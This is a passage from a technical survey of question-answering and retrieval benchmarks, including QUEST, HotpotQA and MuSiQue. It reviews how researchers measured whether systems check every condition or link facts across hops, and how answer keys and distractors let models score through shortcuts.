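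*QUEST* (Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues, 2023) also controls how many entities meet the conditions. Its 3,357 queries are built from Wikipedia category names and cover films, books, plants and animals, as in "1991 Novels set in Iceland". For an intersection, more than 50 entities must meet each condition, and only 2 to 20 may meet both. If a system returned everything that met one condition, at most 39% of its answers (20 out of 51) would be correct. Other queries use "or" and "not", as in "Indian sport films that are not about cricket".

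Systems had to search the Wikipedia text of 325,505 entities, with the category labels removed. The best system in 2023 retrieved 100 candidates and then judged each one. Its average F1 was 27 on single conditions, 28 on two conditions joined by "or", and only 9 on two joined by "and". The queries also differ in how many answers they have, so the gap isn't entirely due to the logic. When the system wrongly accepted an entity for a two-condition intersection, the entity met one of the conditions 83% of the time, so in effect the system often treated "and" as "or".

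QUEST tests whether a system checks every condition, without requiring it to combine facts from different documents. Malaviya and colleagues limited the evidence for each answer to its own Wikipedia page so that people could verify it.

*RoMQA* (Zhong, Shi and colleagues, 2022) offers another way to expose systems that ignore a condition. It groups questions with related conditions from Wikidata into clusters and scores each system by its worst result within a cluster. For example, a cluster might include questions about Pattinson's films by one producer and his films by another. A system that ignored the producer would return the same list both times and could not do well on both. In 2022, large language models given few or no examples scored about the same as naive baselines. Training on whole clusters made models more consistent.

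Good results on QUEST can also come from topical similarity or from what a model already knows about a film. To separate these from checking the conditions, Degenhart, Timman and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval*, re-tested 13 search methods on QUEST and then on LIMIT+, a benchmark they made from 50,000 invented people with lists of things they like. A typical query asks who likes Thin Mints but not the Los Angeles Rams. Their measure was the share of correct entities among a method's top 100 results:

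| Method | QUEST | LIMIT+ |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, a standard word-matching method | 20% | 84% |
| GritLM, a general-purpose neural method | 42% | 9% |
| LogiCol, a neural method trained on set queries | 42% | 2% |

The two best methods on QUEST nearly failed on LIMIT+, which suggests that they succeeded on QUEST by matching meaning. But LIMIT+ strongly favours word matching because its queries and descriptions use the same names, so BM25's 84% doesn't mean that it handles logic. QUEST is also far from solved. The best 2026 result is 42%, below the 48% that Malaviya and colleagues got in 2023 with a retriever they had trained on QUEST.

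Checking the conditions seems to be the easier part of the task. When Degenhart and colleagues gave a language model a list of candidates that included every correct entity, its ranking scored up to 0.97 out of 1.

### Queries over graphs with hidden links

Another group of benchmarks, known as complex query answering, treats a knowledge base as a graph and uses no text. Researchers hide some of the graph's links and test a model only on answers that depend on at least one hidden link, since a simple lookup would find the others. The questions include intersections of two or three conditions.

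Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?*, counted how many links the models actually had to predict. One of their queries asks for actors in a film that was shot in New York and released on Blu-ray, which involves three links. To reach Kirsten Dunst, a model has to predict only one of them, because the other two are in its training data. To reach Andy Serkis it has to predict all three. Answers like Dunst are far more common. Here are the percentages for pure intersections in FB15k-237, which comes from Freebase, and NELL-995:

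| Query | FB15k-237: one link hidden | FB15k-237: all links hidden | NELL-995: one link hidden | NELL-995: all links hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two conditions | 96.0 | 4.0 | 94.0 | 6.0 |
| Three conditions | 91.6 | 0.2 | 87.4 | 0.5 |

This follows from how the benchmarks hide links. Suppose that each link has the same chance *f* of being hidden, independently of the others. A two-condition answer has both links hidden with probability *f*², and at least one hidden with probability 2*f* − *f*². Among the answers that count, the share with both hidden is therefore

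*f*² / (2*f* − *f*²) = *f* / (2 − *f*)

If one link in ten is hidden, that comes to about 5%, close to the measured figures. Gregucci and colleagues point out that researchers designed the split between visible and hidden links for predicting single links, and others reused it for complex queries.

They then built new versions of the benchmarks with equal numbers of answers at each level of difficulty. On three-condition queries over FB15k-237, the score of QTO, one of the best methods, fell from 54.6 to 10.1. (The score is 100 if the method always ranks a correct answer first and 50 if it always ranks one second.) So the old scores had mostly measured how well a method predicts one missing link while looking up or remembering the rest. Each condition in these queries still rules out wrong answers, but a three-condition query usually had only one hard step.

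### Missing facts and wrong answer keys

Real knowledge bases have unintentional gaps, which can leave correct answers out of the answer keys. The key for an intersection question includes an entity only if the knowledge base records that it meets every condition. If Freebase held 80% of the relevant facts of each kind, and the gaps were independent, an entity that meets two conditions would have a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of being in the key. A system that named a correct entity missing from the key would be marked wrong.

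Missing facts affect the other question types differently. If the newest school that Rutherford attended has no recorded founding date, the answer key for the superlative question will name an older one. In a query with "not", a missing fact adds a wrong answer to the key, such as a cricket film not labelled as one. Missing facts can also let a redundant condition pass the conjunction rule. If all 20 films are in English but Freebase records the language of only 12, "in English" appears to shrink the answer set and is accepted as a useful condition.

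Wikipedia's categories are also incomplete. Malaviya and colleagues checked a sample of entities that their best system had returned but that were missing from QUEST's answer key. They judged that 29% of them were correct, and nearly all of these were missing because Wikipedia's editors had left them out of a category.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, checked more than 1,000 questions from 16 knowledge-base benchmarks by hand, with two people reviewing each question. On average, they judged only 57% correct. They judged 52% of 100 sampled questions correct for WebQuestionsSP and 49.3% of 300 for ComplexWebQuestions, with a margin of error of about six points. At the time, around 30 recent papers had used one or both of these benchmarks.

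They found several kinds of error:

- Some keys are wrong. One ComplexWebQuestions item asks for the time zone of a place whose time zone is Central Western, which answers itself, and the key lists forms of government.
- Some are out of date. WebQuestionsSP names Ollanta Humala as the current president of Peru, but he left office in 2016.
- Some are incomplete, and list only one of several correct answers.
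- Some questions are ambiguous or garbled. One asks about the author of "Notes from My Travels 's husband", with the answer Brad Pitt. Zhang and colleagues say that no such book exists, but Angelina Jolie did write *Notes from My Travels*, so a worker probably mangled a question about the author's husband.

Zhang and colleagues counted incomplete keys and poor questions against a benchmark as well as false answers, so the 49.3% does not mean that half of the recorded answers are false. Talmor and Berant found fewer problems in 2018. Wrong keys, ambiguity and bad paraphrases each explained 11.5% of the human failures, and together they affected about 13 of every 100 questions overall. The analysis covered only the failures, though, so it missed incomplete keys whenever a person gave one of the listed answers. Some answers have also gone out of date since then.

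Zhu and colleagues' best result on ComplexWebQuestions when the system was not given the question type was 59.6%, about ten points above the share of questions that Zhang and colleagues judged correct. A system can score above that share by naming a listed answer when the key is incomplete, or by searching Freebase and reproducing its mistakes. High scores may therefore partly reflect agreement with Freebase, which produced the key.

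Newer benchmarks are not necessarily better. Dynamic-KGQA, from 2025, uses a language model to write its questions, and Zhang and colleagues judged 45% of a sample correct. One question asks for an actor who starred in *The Hospital* and was born in the same country as Albert Einstein. The recorded answer is George C. Scott, who was born in the United States, not Germany, so he meets only the first condition. Another asks for an American professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who worked in the city where Charles V. Bardeen died. That city is Madison, so the second condition excludes nobody.

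Zhang and colleagues built their own benchmark, KGQAGen-10k, with a language model that writes questions and a program that runs each query on Wikidata to confirm the answer. They found 11 flawed questions in a sample of 300. A question with a correct answer can still contain redundant conditions, as two examples in the language model's instructions show. One asks which Nobel Peace Prize nominee founded the International Volapük Academy, but the data supplied with it lists only one founder. The other identifies a journal by its publisher, its editor and the older journal it replaced, although the older journal alone is enough to identify it.

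A program could catch such cases by deleting each condition in turn and rerunning the query. If the answers stay the same, the condition is redundant. The check takes one extra query per condition, but it covers only the facts in the knowledge base, so a web page, or the ten paragraphs given to a system, might still let a solver skip a condition.

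## Can the questions be answered without linking the facts?

HotpotQA's questions have no database queries to rerun with a condition deleted, but researchers can run a similar test by withholding part of the text from a solver. Several groups did so in 2019 and 2020 and found that most of the bridge questions could be answered in the distractor setting without linking two facts. The systems they tested are long out of date, but a 2026 test of newer models on another benchmark, MuSiQue, found the same weakness. When Tao and colleagues removed one hop's evidence from questions that three models had answered correctly, the models failed on only 25% to 29% of them.

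### Reading one paragraph at a time

Min and colleagues built a model that cannot combine paragraphs. It uses BERT and handles each HotpotQA question in three steps:

1. It reads the question together with one of the ten paragraphs, and repeats this separately for the other nine.
2. For each paragraph it produces a candidate answer (a phrase from the text, "yes" or "no") and a score for how likely it is that the paragraph contains no answer.
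3. It returns the candidate from the paragraph where that score is lowest.

Its F1 was 67.08. HotpotQA's own baseline, which reads all ten paragraphs together, scored 58.28 on the same questions. Part of that gap comes from BERT, which was a much stronger language model than anything in the baseline. A fairer comparison is with other systems that used BERT, the best of which scored 69.76 on the public leaderboard in March 2019.

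They also tested graduate students in language processing on 200 bridge questions. HotpotQA uses this label for every question written about two linked articles, whether a chain or an intersection. One group saw all ten paragraphs and scored 87.37. Another saw nine, without the supporting paragraph that lacks the answer. For the Radiohead question, this would mean seeing Thom Yorke's paragraph but not the band's. The second group scored 82.06. The groups were made up of different people, so the five-point gap is only approximate.

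### Why one hop was often enough

To find out why, Min and colleagues went through 100 bridge questions by hand, each with its ten paragraphs:

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Needs two hops | 27% | In which city is the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology? (The distractors include other universities.) |
| Weak distractors | 35% | Which government position did the actress who played Corliss Archer hold? (Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held one.) |
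| Redundant evidence | 26% | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? |
| Plainly one hop | 8% | When was Poison's album "Shut Up, Make Love" released? |
| Wrong or ambiguous answer key | 4% | |

The students did better than these shares suggest. If they had earned points only on the 69% of questions that one hop can solve, and had averaged their full-context score of 87 on those, they would have scored about 60 instead of 82. The other points probably came from partial credit, general knowledge and lucky guesses. Min and colleagues note that a solver can often narrow a two-hop question to two or three candidates of the right type and then guess.

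The bonobo question, which asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese reserve protects, has weak distractors. The question gives the reserve's French name, Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, so the search for distractors by shared words returned places: three nature reserves in France and the Caribbean, a national park in Guadeloupe, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana, a French village and two small islands. The closest alternative to the bonobo is the goats on one of the islands, and the text gives no former name for them. Only the bonobo paragraph gives an animal's former name, in the words "formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee". In the notation used earlier for the Versus question, the set A of possible second-hop answers therefore has one member, and a distractor about another renamed animal would have added a second.

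Min and colleagues tested how well a model can answer from such clues by cutting each question down to five words, starting with the question word. The model's F1 fell only from 67.08 to 52.13. The bonobo question becomes "What is the former name", which mentions neither the reserve nor an animal. Those words are still enough to find the answer, because no other paragraph in the set gives a former name for anything.

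Redundant evidence is another form of the intersection problem from the previous section. The Kaiser question asks for someone who founded Kaiser Ventures and was called the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company has one founder, so the first condition alone identifies him. Better distractors can't fix this, because he would still be the only founder even if the solver had to search the whole web. *Performance Prediction for Multi-hop Questions* (Samadi and Rafiei, 2023) gives another case, a question about a consultant with the stage name Aladin. His own article mentions both the stage name and the consulting, and the other supporting document is a general article on management consulting.

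This also helps to explain why Yang and colleagues estimated that only 6% of HotpotQA's questions need a single paragraph. They classified questions by where the facts appear, whereas Min and colleagues considered which facts a solver needs. Yang and colleagues therefore counted the question about the Pittsburgh Pirate nicknamed "The Cobra" as multi-hop because its two conditions appear in two paragraphs, although the nickname alone identifies him.

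Comparison questions held up better. Min and colleagues sorted them with a set of rules:

| Type of comparison | Share | One-paragraph model's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both facts, such as which of two writers was born first | 45% | 54.46 |
| May need both, such as whether two things are both magazines | 36% | 56.16 |
| Needs one, such as which of two writers was from England | 17% | 70.54 |

Most comparison questions have two possible answers, so a score around 55 is close to guessing. *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (Min, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) supports this with an experiment that reversed 665 comparison questions, for example by changing "earlier" to "later". The same one-paragraph model scored 54.65 on the originals and 32.49 on the reversed versions. Its average was 19.27 when each pair was given the lower of its two scores.

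### One sentence, or no documents at all

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested a model that scores each sentence against the question without seeing any other sentence, then picks the one most likely to contain the answer. It picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions and 66.1% of WikiHop questions, compared with about 5% and 7% for a random choice. On the single-paragraph questions of SQuAD, the figure was 88.0%.

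One of their examples asks for the head-office city of the hotel company that the Oberoi family belongs to. The solver is meant to go from the family to the Oberoi Group, then to Delhi. But the sentence with the answer describes "a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", which repeats so much of the question that a solver can find it by matching words. These percentages somewhat overstate how well the model can answer the questions, because finding the right sentence is easier than finding the answer inside it. Chen and Durrett note that a few HotpotQA sentences contain several plausible answers.

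Chen and Durrett also built a model that reads only the question and WikiHop's list of possible answers to it, without the documents. It got 59.7% right. A version of BiDAF that did read the documents had scored 42.9% in the paper that introduced WikiHop, and the three newer systems that Chen and Durrett list scored between 56.0% and 64.8%. Welbl and colleagues had removed the questions in which one document gave away the answer, but their filter did not look for links between the question and the options. For example, when a question asks for someone's employer and only one option is an organisation that could employ people, a model can choose it without reading the documents.

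HotpotQA normally has no answer options, so Chen and Durrett made it multiple choice by mixing the right answer with nine random entities from the paragraphs. The model without documents scored 68.0%, and two models that read the paragraphs scored 68.8% and 70.0%. Random entities are easy to rule out, which inflates all three scores. But reading the paragraphs added at most two points, so this version of the test hardly measured reading, let alone linking facts.

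### Did the systems take the shortcuts?

To test whether systems use the shortcuts in the data, Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, added false answers that would mislead only a system that skipped the first hop. They first read 50 bridge questions and found that 26 could be answered directly by matching words. One asks what the football body IFFHS voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. No distractor mentions such a vote, so a solver can find "World's Best Goalkeeper" without knowing who the father is.

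Their program then wrote false paragraphs. One question asks for the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier worked as a software engineer. The company is Tata Consultancy Services and the answer is Mumbai. The program worked as follows:

1. It copied the paragraph that contains the answer.
2. It replaced the answer with a similar word, so that Mumbai became Delhi.
3. It replaced the company's name with a random article title. The copy now describes an Indian technology company called Valencia Street Circuit, with headquarters in Delhi.
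4. It added a genuine paragraph that mentions the borrowed title, so that a system couldn't spot the fake by its unfamiliar name.

Mumbai is still the only correct answer, because Warrier never worked for Valencia Street Circuit. A solver that follows the chain is safe, while one that looks for a company headquarters now has two cities to choose from. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 altered examples and found no fake that contradicted the real answer. They replaced old distractors with the new paragraphs, so the amount of text stayed about the same, and tested four models. The figures are exact-match scores:

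| Model | Ordinary test | Test with fakes | Test with fakes, after training on fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA baseline design | 42.3 | 26.7 | 37.7 |
| Same, also trained to pick out supporting sentences | 43.1 | 34.0 | 44.7 |
| Model with two reasoning steps | 47.7 | 34.7 | 40.7 |
| Same, also trained to pick out supporting sentences | 46.4 | 32.3 | 46.9 |

Jiang and Bansal did not change the comparison questions, which make up 21% of the test, so the baseline's 16-point drop works out to about 20 points on the questions they changed. In 96% of the cases where the fake paragraphs turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer came at least partly from a fake paragraph. Some of the loss could be due to the strangeness of the text, since no ordinary article describes a racing circuit as a software company. But strangeness alone would not lead a model to pick the false city, and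 nothing would point a model to that city if it had found Tata first.

*Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) found that word matching was common in a sample of HotpotQA but not in 2WikiMultiHopQA. 2WikiMultiHopQA had a different bias, in that its supporting facts tended to be in the first sentence of a paragraph.

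Jiang and Bansal recommend a vague final hop, which gives a solver fewer words to match. They cite the question about Corliss Archer as a good example, because "what government position" is so general. Min and colleagues put the same question in their weak-distractor group. If only one person in the ten paragraphs has held a government position, a solver can find the answer by its type, even without matching words.

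Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) tested whether multi-hop systems can also answer the separate parts of a question. They split 1,000 HotpotQA bridge questions into two parts, checked them by hand, and put each whole question and both its parts to three leading systems. One question asks when Guns N' Roses did a promotional song for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York detective. One system correctly answered "1999". Asked only for the film, it answered *True Lies*, from a distractor, instead of *End of Days*. It could still give the right year because the band's name is enough to find it.

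By exact match, the systems failed at least one part of 50% to 60% of the questions that they had answered correctly as a whole. Some of those failures were correct answers in slightly different words, so Tang and colleagues also used a looser match. Their counts for it give these shares:

| System | Failed at least one part | Failed only the first part |
|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 49% | 23% |
| DecompRC | 38% | 22% |
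| CogQA | 39% | 25% |

A shortcut best explains the cases in the last column, because the system found the answer but could not name the bridge. The other failures are harder to interpret. The second part has the same answer as the whole question, so a system that gets only the whole question right may be handling short questions badly after training on long ones. A system could also identify the film while working on the long question but miss it when asked separately. A reasonable estimate is therefore that roughly a quarter of correct answers are clear cases of a shortcut, though the true share could be considerably higher or lower.

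Linking the facts helped a little in *Do Multi-hop Readers Dream of Reasoning Chains?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2019). On questions other than comparisons, BERT's F1 was 77.86 when it was given only the paragraph with the answer and 79.15 when it was given both supporting paragraphs in the right order. Adding a component that compares the two paragraphs raised BERT's score to 80.77, and raised that of the HotpotQA baseline design, also given both paragraphs, from 70.75 to 74.26. The test leaves little room for a large gain, though, because a system that already has the right paragraph doesn't have to rule out the others, which is the main job of the first hop.

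### Harder distractors

If weak distractors are the problem, better ones should solve it. Min and colleagues retrieved 50 paragraphs for each question by word overlap, as Yang and colleagues had done, and kept the eight that their one-paragraph model rated most likely to contain the answer. They also made a version in which the distractors had to be about the same type of entity as the supporting paragraphs. Then they retrained the model on the harder distractors and tested it again:

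| Training distractors | Tested on original | Tested on harder | Tested on harder, same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 46.84 | 40.73 |
| Harder | 59.12 | 60.10 | 58.42 |

A model that cannot link paragraphs lost 20 points on the hard distractors, but regained 13 after retraining. It still read one paragraph at a time, so it had not learned to link facts. The drop before retraining therefore makes the test look more effective than it is. The model may have found other clues in the wording of the questions, or it may have learned to recognise the kind of paragraph that misled it before retraining. In the second case, a new set of hard distractors would lower the score again.

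An experiment by Min, Zhong and colleagues makes the original drop look less impressive. They replaced the distractors with new ones picked by HotpotQA's own method, with no attempt to make them harder, and the same one-paragraph model's score fell from 67.08 to 44.68, slightly below its score on the deliberately hard set. A copy of the model trained only on single-hop questions fell much less, from 56.27 to 49.64. Much of the original score therefore seems to have depended on patterns in the original distractors that the model had learned in training, and almost any change of distractors would have exposed this.

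They also used models trained only on single-hop questions to estimate how much of HotpotQA is easy. Three such models all got at least part of the answer right on 3,426 of the 7,405 development questions, or 46%. On the remaining questions, the hardest they could isolate, their own system, which splits a question and answers the parts in turn, scored 58.74 out of 100. The one-paragraph model, which can't link facts, still scored 53.38.

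### A hard search is not a reasoning step

The other proposed remedy is the open-domain setting, where Wikipedia itself provides millions of distractors. Scores do fall sharply there, but the pattern is suspiciously similar for a system that can read across paragraphs and one that can't:

| System and question type | Distractor F1 | Open-domain F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA baseline, bridge | 59.09 | 30.42 |
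| HotpotQA baseline, comparison | 55.05 | 50.70 |
| One-paragraph BERT, bridge | 69.41 | 34.77 |
| One-paragraph BERT, comparison | 57.81 | 52.85 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to retrieval, since most bridge questions leave out the second search term. For example, the bonobo question has no words that would lead a word-matching search to a page about bonobos.

Min and colleagues separated the effect of the search from the effect of the extra text. Over both question types, the one-paragraph model scored 67.08 in the distractor setting, 38.40 with ten retrieved paragraphs, and 39.12 with 500. When they added the two supporting paragraphs to the 500, it scored 53.12, still without linking facts. Half of the 28 points lost between the distractor setting and the 500 retrieved paragraphs were therefore due to missing supporting paragraphs, and the other half to the larger number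 of wrong ones.

Qi, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation*, showed what a second search can add. One of their examples asks which novel by the author of *Armada* Steven Spielberg will turn into a film. The question doesn't name the author, Ernest Cline. Their system, GoldEn Retriever, first searches for *Armada*, reads the results, and picks Cline's name from them as its next query. It keeps five paragraphs from each search. They compared it with a single search that keeps ten, using the same reader to answer the question each time:

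| Search method | Found both supporting pages | Answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One search, HotpotQA's engine | 28.21% | 36.34 |
| One search, better engine | 36.91% | 38.19 |
| Two searches | 61.01% | 49.79 |

Picking out Cline's name is a real hop because the second query depends on what the first one found, and in that sense the open-domain setting does test linking. But a failure there can also come from a poor search engine. Samadi and Rafiei estimated how often a searcher needs the first page to find the second. They counted a question and a page as connected if they shared a term that appears in fewer than one in 1,000 documents. By that measure, about 20% of HotpotQA's training questions were directly connected to only one page, so a searcher had to go through it to reach the other. In 14% the question was connected to each page separately, and in 63% the question and both pages were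 all connected to one another, so either route was possible. These figures are rough because, in a collection of five million paragraphs, a term that rare can still appear in nearly 5,000 of them, and sharing it doesn't guarantee that a page will be among the top ten results.

Success in the open-domain setting doesn't show that a system linked the facts. Once the search has found both pages, the reading model has a short list of paragraphs and can use the same shortcuts as before. A system might need the name "bonobo" to find the right page, but after that it can take the answer from the words "formerly called" without checking that the Lomako reserve protects bonobos. If a different search brings up the bonobo page first, the system doesn't need the fact about the reserve at all.

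## Can a question be built so that every hop is needed?

Harder distractors and bigger searches lower scores, but a low score doesn't show that a solver has to link the facts. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test that estimates how much of a model's score could come from handling each fact separately. A year later the same group built MuSiQue, discarding questions that a model could answer with one hop hidden.

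### Measuring disconnected reasoning

One example question asks which country gained independence when the Cold War started. A model is meant to link the Cold War to 1947, then 1947 to India. But if only one of the supplied paragraphs mentions the Cold War, and only one describes a country becoming independent, a model can pick out both and answer "India" without comparing the years. Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning. In connected reasoning, what the model learns from one fact affects how it selects or uses another.

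The answer alone doesn't reveal which kind of reasoning took place, so they run the model on incomplete inputs. With two supporting paragraphs, the test works like this:

1. Remove one supporting paragraph, keep the other along with the distractors, and record the model's answer and its confidence.
2. Put that paragraph back, remove the other one, and record the answer and confidence again.
3. Keep whichever answer has the higher confidence and score it in the usual way.

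If that answer is right, the question counts as solved by disconnected reasoning, because neither run contained both facts and picking the more confident answer doesn't connect them. For example, when asked how the founder of Versus died, a model without the Versus paragraph still has the fact that a gunman shot Gianni Versace. Without Versace's paragraph, it has no cause of death and should answer with low confidence. The shooting is therefore the more confident answer, and the test detects the shortcut.

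In general, let C be the supplied text and F the set of supporting facts. A model M reasons disconnectedly on a question Q if F splits into two non-empty parts, F₁ and F₂, such that a trivial combination of

M(Q, C without F₁) and M(Q, C without F₂)

gives the right output. For answers, the trivial combination is the more confident one. When the task is to name the supporting paragraphs, it is the union of the two lists. A set of n facts has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 such splits, which is one for two facts, three for three and seven for four. The test tries them all and keeps the best result, since a model might link two facts out of three and ignore the last.

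A model's DiRe score measures how much of its ordinary score it could get from incomplete inputs. For each question, the researchers take the lower of the model's ordinary score and its score on the incomplete inputs, then average the results. They attribute the rest of the ordinary score to connected reasoning. A benchmark's DiRe score measures how high a model can score on it using shortcuts. To calculate it, the researchers train a strong model on incomplete inputs and test it on more of them.

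XLNet, a 2019 language model, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 of those points came from connected reasoning. A much simpler network based on the HotpotQA baseline scored 60.2, with about as many points from connected reasoning, so most of XLNet's gain came from disconnected reasoning. HotpotQA's DiRe score, which measures how well a model can do through disconnected reasoning, was 59.8 for answers and 91.2 for identifying the supporting paragraphs. Asking for evidence was meant to check the reasoning path, but the supporting paragraphs were easier to find without connected reasoning than the answers were.

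As a check, Trivedi and colleagues trained an XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time, so it cannot link facts across paragraphs. Its scores on the complete and incomplete inputs were nearly identical, as expected. The estimate can go wrong when a model has already learned the missing fact in training. A model that has learned that the Cold War began in 1947 doesn't need the paragraph that gives the date, so it can pass the incomplete test even if it links the facts properly. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which matters more for current models than it did in 2020.

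They also proposed a stricter question format. The model gets each question three times, once with both supporting paragraphs and twice with one missing, and has to judge each time whether the text is sufficient. It gets no credit for the question if any of these judgements is wrong. In this format, HotpotQA's DiRe score on answers fell from 59.8 to 40.7. The format also lowered the score more than the fake paragraphs that Jiang and Bansal had added. On a joint measure of answers and supporting sentences, the DiRe score was 47 with the fake paragraphs, 36 with the stricter format and 33 with both.

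### Why adding hops is not enough

In their work on MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues argued that longer chains don't make cheating harder. Suppose a model answers each single hop correctly with probability p, and the hops are independent. It then gets a k-hop question right by the intended route with probability at most pᵏ. A model that jumps straight to the last hop, without the answers to the earlier ones, succeeds with some probability r, which doesn't depend on k because the model attempts only one hop.

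The table uses p = 0.9 and, for illustration, r = 0.7:

| Hops | Intended route, at most | Last hop only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

By four hops, the shortcut is the better strategy. Benchmark builders can't control p, so they have to make r at least smaller than pᵏ. That only ensures that the intended route succeeds more often than the shortcut. If r were 0.5, a model that never linked anything would still get half the questions right, so builders want r to be far below p.

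The results on MuSiQue fit this picture fairly well. One model splits each question into parts and answers them in turn. Its F1 was 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop. Taking the square, cube and fourth roots gives 0.76, 0.78 and 0.73 per hop, so the score falls about as fast as pᵏ would if the model got each of k hops right with probability p. Another model, which reads all the paragraphs and answers in one go, had an F1 of around 42 whatever the number of hops, and beat the step-by-step model by about 14 points on four-hop questions. F1 is not a probability, and the second model may link some of the hops, so the match is only suggestive.

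### The masking condition

To make r small, the builders need to detect questions whose last hop is easy on its own. Their example is a HotpotQA question about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. Only one person in the supplied paragraphs is best known for a satirical novel, so a solver can find the novel without identifying the author.

The check is to hide the earlier answer and see whether a strong model can still answer. Write a question as single-hop questions q₁, q₂ and so on, with answers a₁, a₂ and so on, and draw an arrow from qⱼ to qᵢ whenever qᵢ mentions aⱼ. Let C be the supplied paragraphs and M a strong trained model. The question passes if

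M(qᵢ with aⱼ hidden, C) ≠ aᵢ for every arrow qⱼ → qᵢ, and

M(qᵢ, no paragraphs) ≠ aᵢ for every qᵢ.

The first line requires the model to fail each hop when it has the text but not the previous answer. The second requires it to fail each hop when it has the previous answer but no text, which rules out questions it can answer from memory. For the Versus question, the first line amounts to giving the model "Why did ___ die?" with the ten paragraphs. If only one of them contains a cause of death, the model will probably answer correctly, and the question fails the test. In the earlier notation, this tests whether the set A of possible second-hop answers has a single member that a model can identify.

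### The eight steps

MuSiQue builds its multi-hop questions from existing single-hop ones instead of asking people to invent them from scratch. It gets so many candidates this way that it can discard most of them.

1. They pooled questions from five Wikipedia-based datasets, including SQuAD, each with its paragraph and answer. They dropped any question for which none of five trained models got even one word of the answer right, because these were likely to be annotation errors. They also dropped paragraphs of under 20 or over 300 words.
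2. They looked for pairs in which the answer to one question (the head) is a named entity that appears in the other (the tail). "Who was the first President of Namibia?" and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" make such a pair. Three automatic checks had to confirm that both mentions refer to the same entity.
3. They filtered the pairs with Longformer, a 2020 language model for long texts. Two copies tried each head question with no paragraph, and the question survived if their average F1 was below 50. They then tried each tail question with the bridge entity hidden ("Who succeeded ___?"), using the supporting paragraph and nine distractors. A tail survived if the average F1 was at most 25, or at most 75 when the models also failed to identify the supporting paragraph reliably. About 74.5% of the heads and 26.5% of the tails passed.
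4. They joined the surviving pairs into graphs of six shapes with two to four hops. They used each bridge entity in at most 25 questions, and removed any question that was contained in a longer one.
5. They divided the questions so that the training set shares no single-hop question, no answer to a single-hop question and no supporting paragraph with the development or test sets.
6. They gave each question 20 paragraphs. The distractors come from the supporting paragraphs of other single-hop questions, and a search picks those that share words with the question's hops, leaving out the intermediate answers.
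7. They paid 17 crowd workers, selected from 100, to turn each graph into a natural question. The workers first checked that the bridge mentions matched, and they rejected 8% of them.
8. They gave each question an unanswerable twin. A program picks one hop at random and rebuilds the context so that the hop's answer appears in none of the 20 paragraphs.

The answerable version, which most researchers mean by MuSiQue, has 24,814 questions. The wording cost about $11,000.

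### Chains that meet

Here are the six shapes, with the number of development questions of each. The chain counts come from Bänziger and colleagues, and the rest follow from MuSiQue's totals:

| Shape | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop chain | Who succeeded the first President of Namibia? | 1,252 |
| Three-hop chain | The currency used where Billy Giles died | 568 |
| Three hops, two branches meeting at the last | When the first McDonald's opened in Horndean's country | 192 |
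| Four-hop chain | When Napoleon occupied the city where Marie Antoinette's mother died | 246 |
| Four hops, two branches meeting at the third | The number of Germans in a former Portuguese colony | 159, together with the next shape |
| Four hops, a two-hop and a one-hop branch meeting at the last | When the captors of Malakoff reached the Caribbean | |

(The examples are shortened, and the real questions describe McDonald's, Marie Antoinette and the others without naming them.)

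The three branching shapes mix chains with intersections. The clearest case is the question about Germans. One branch finds that Aruba's continent is South America, and another finds that the home country of someone called Prazeres is Portugal. The third hop looks for a Portuguese colony in South America. Only Brazil meets both conditions, and the last hop looks up its German population. In the other two shapes, the last hop needs both earlier answers, as in "When did the French come to the Caribbean?"

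The masking test covers each arrow separately, so the model must fail to answer the third hop with "South America" hidden and again with "Portugal" hidden. The conjunction rule for ComplexWebQuestions had no such check and let through questions with a redundant condition. However, the masking test can miss shortcuts that the model doesn't find. A reader who knows some history and sees only "a colonial holding governed by Portugal" would probably guess Brazil first.

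### How it compares with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA

Trivedi and colleagues trained the same kinds of model on about 20,000 questions from each benchmark, so that the amount of training data would not affect the comparison. A pool of seven crowd workers also answered 125 questions from each, with three answers to every question. The figures are answer F1:

| Solver | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
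|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Best model that can link paragraphs | 74.9 | 79.8 | 49.8 |
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model that sees only the paragraphs | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Model that sees only the question | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| DiRe score | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

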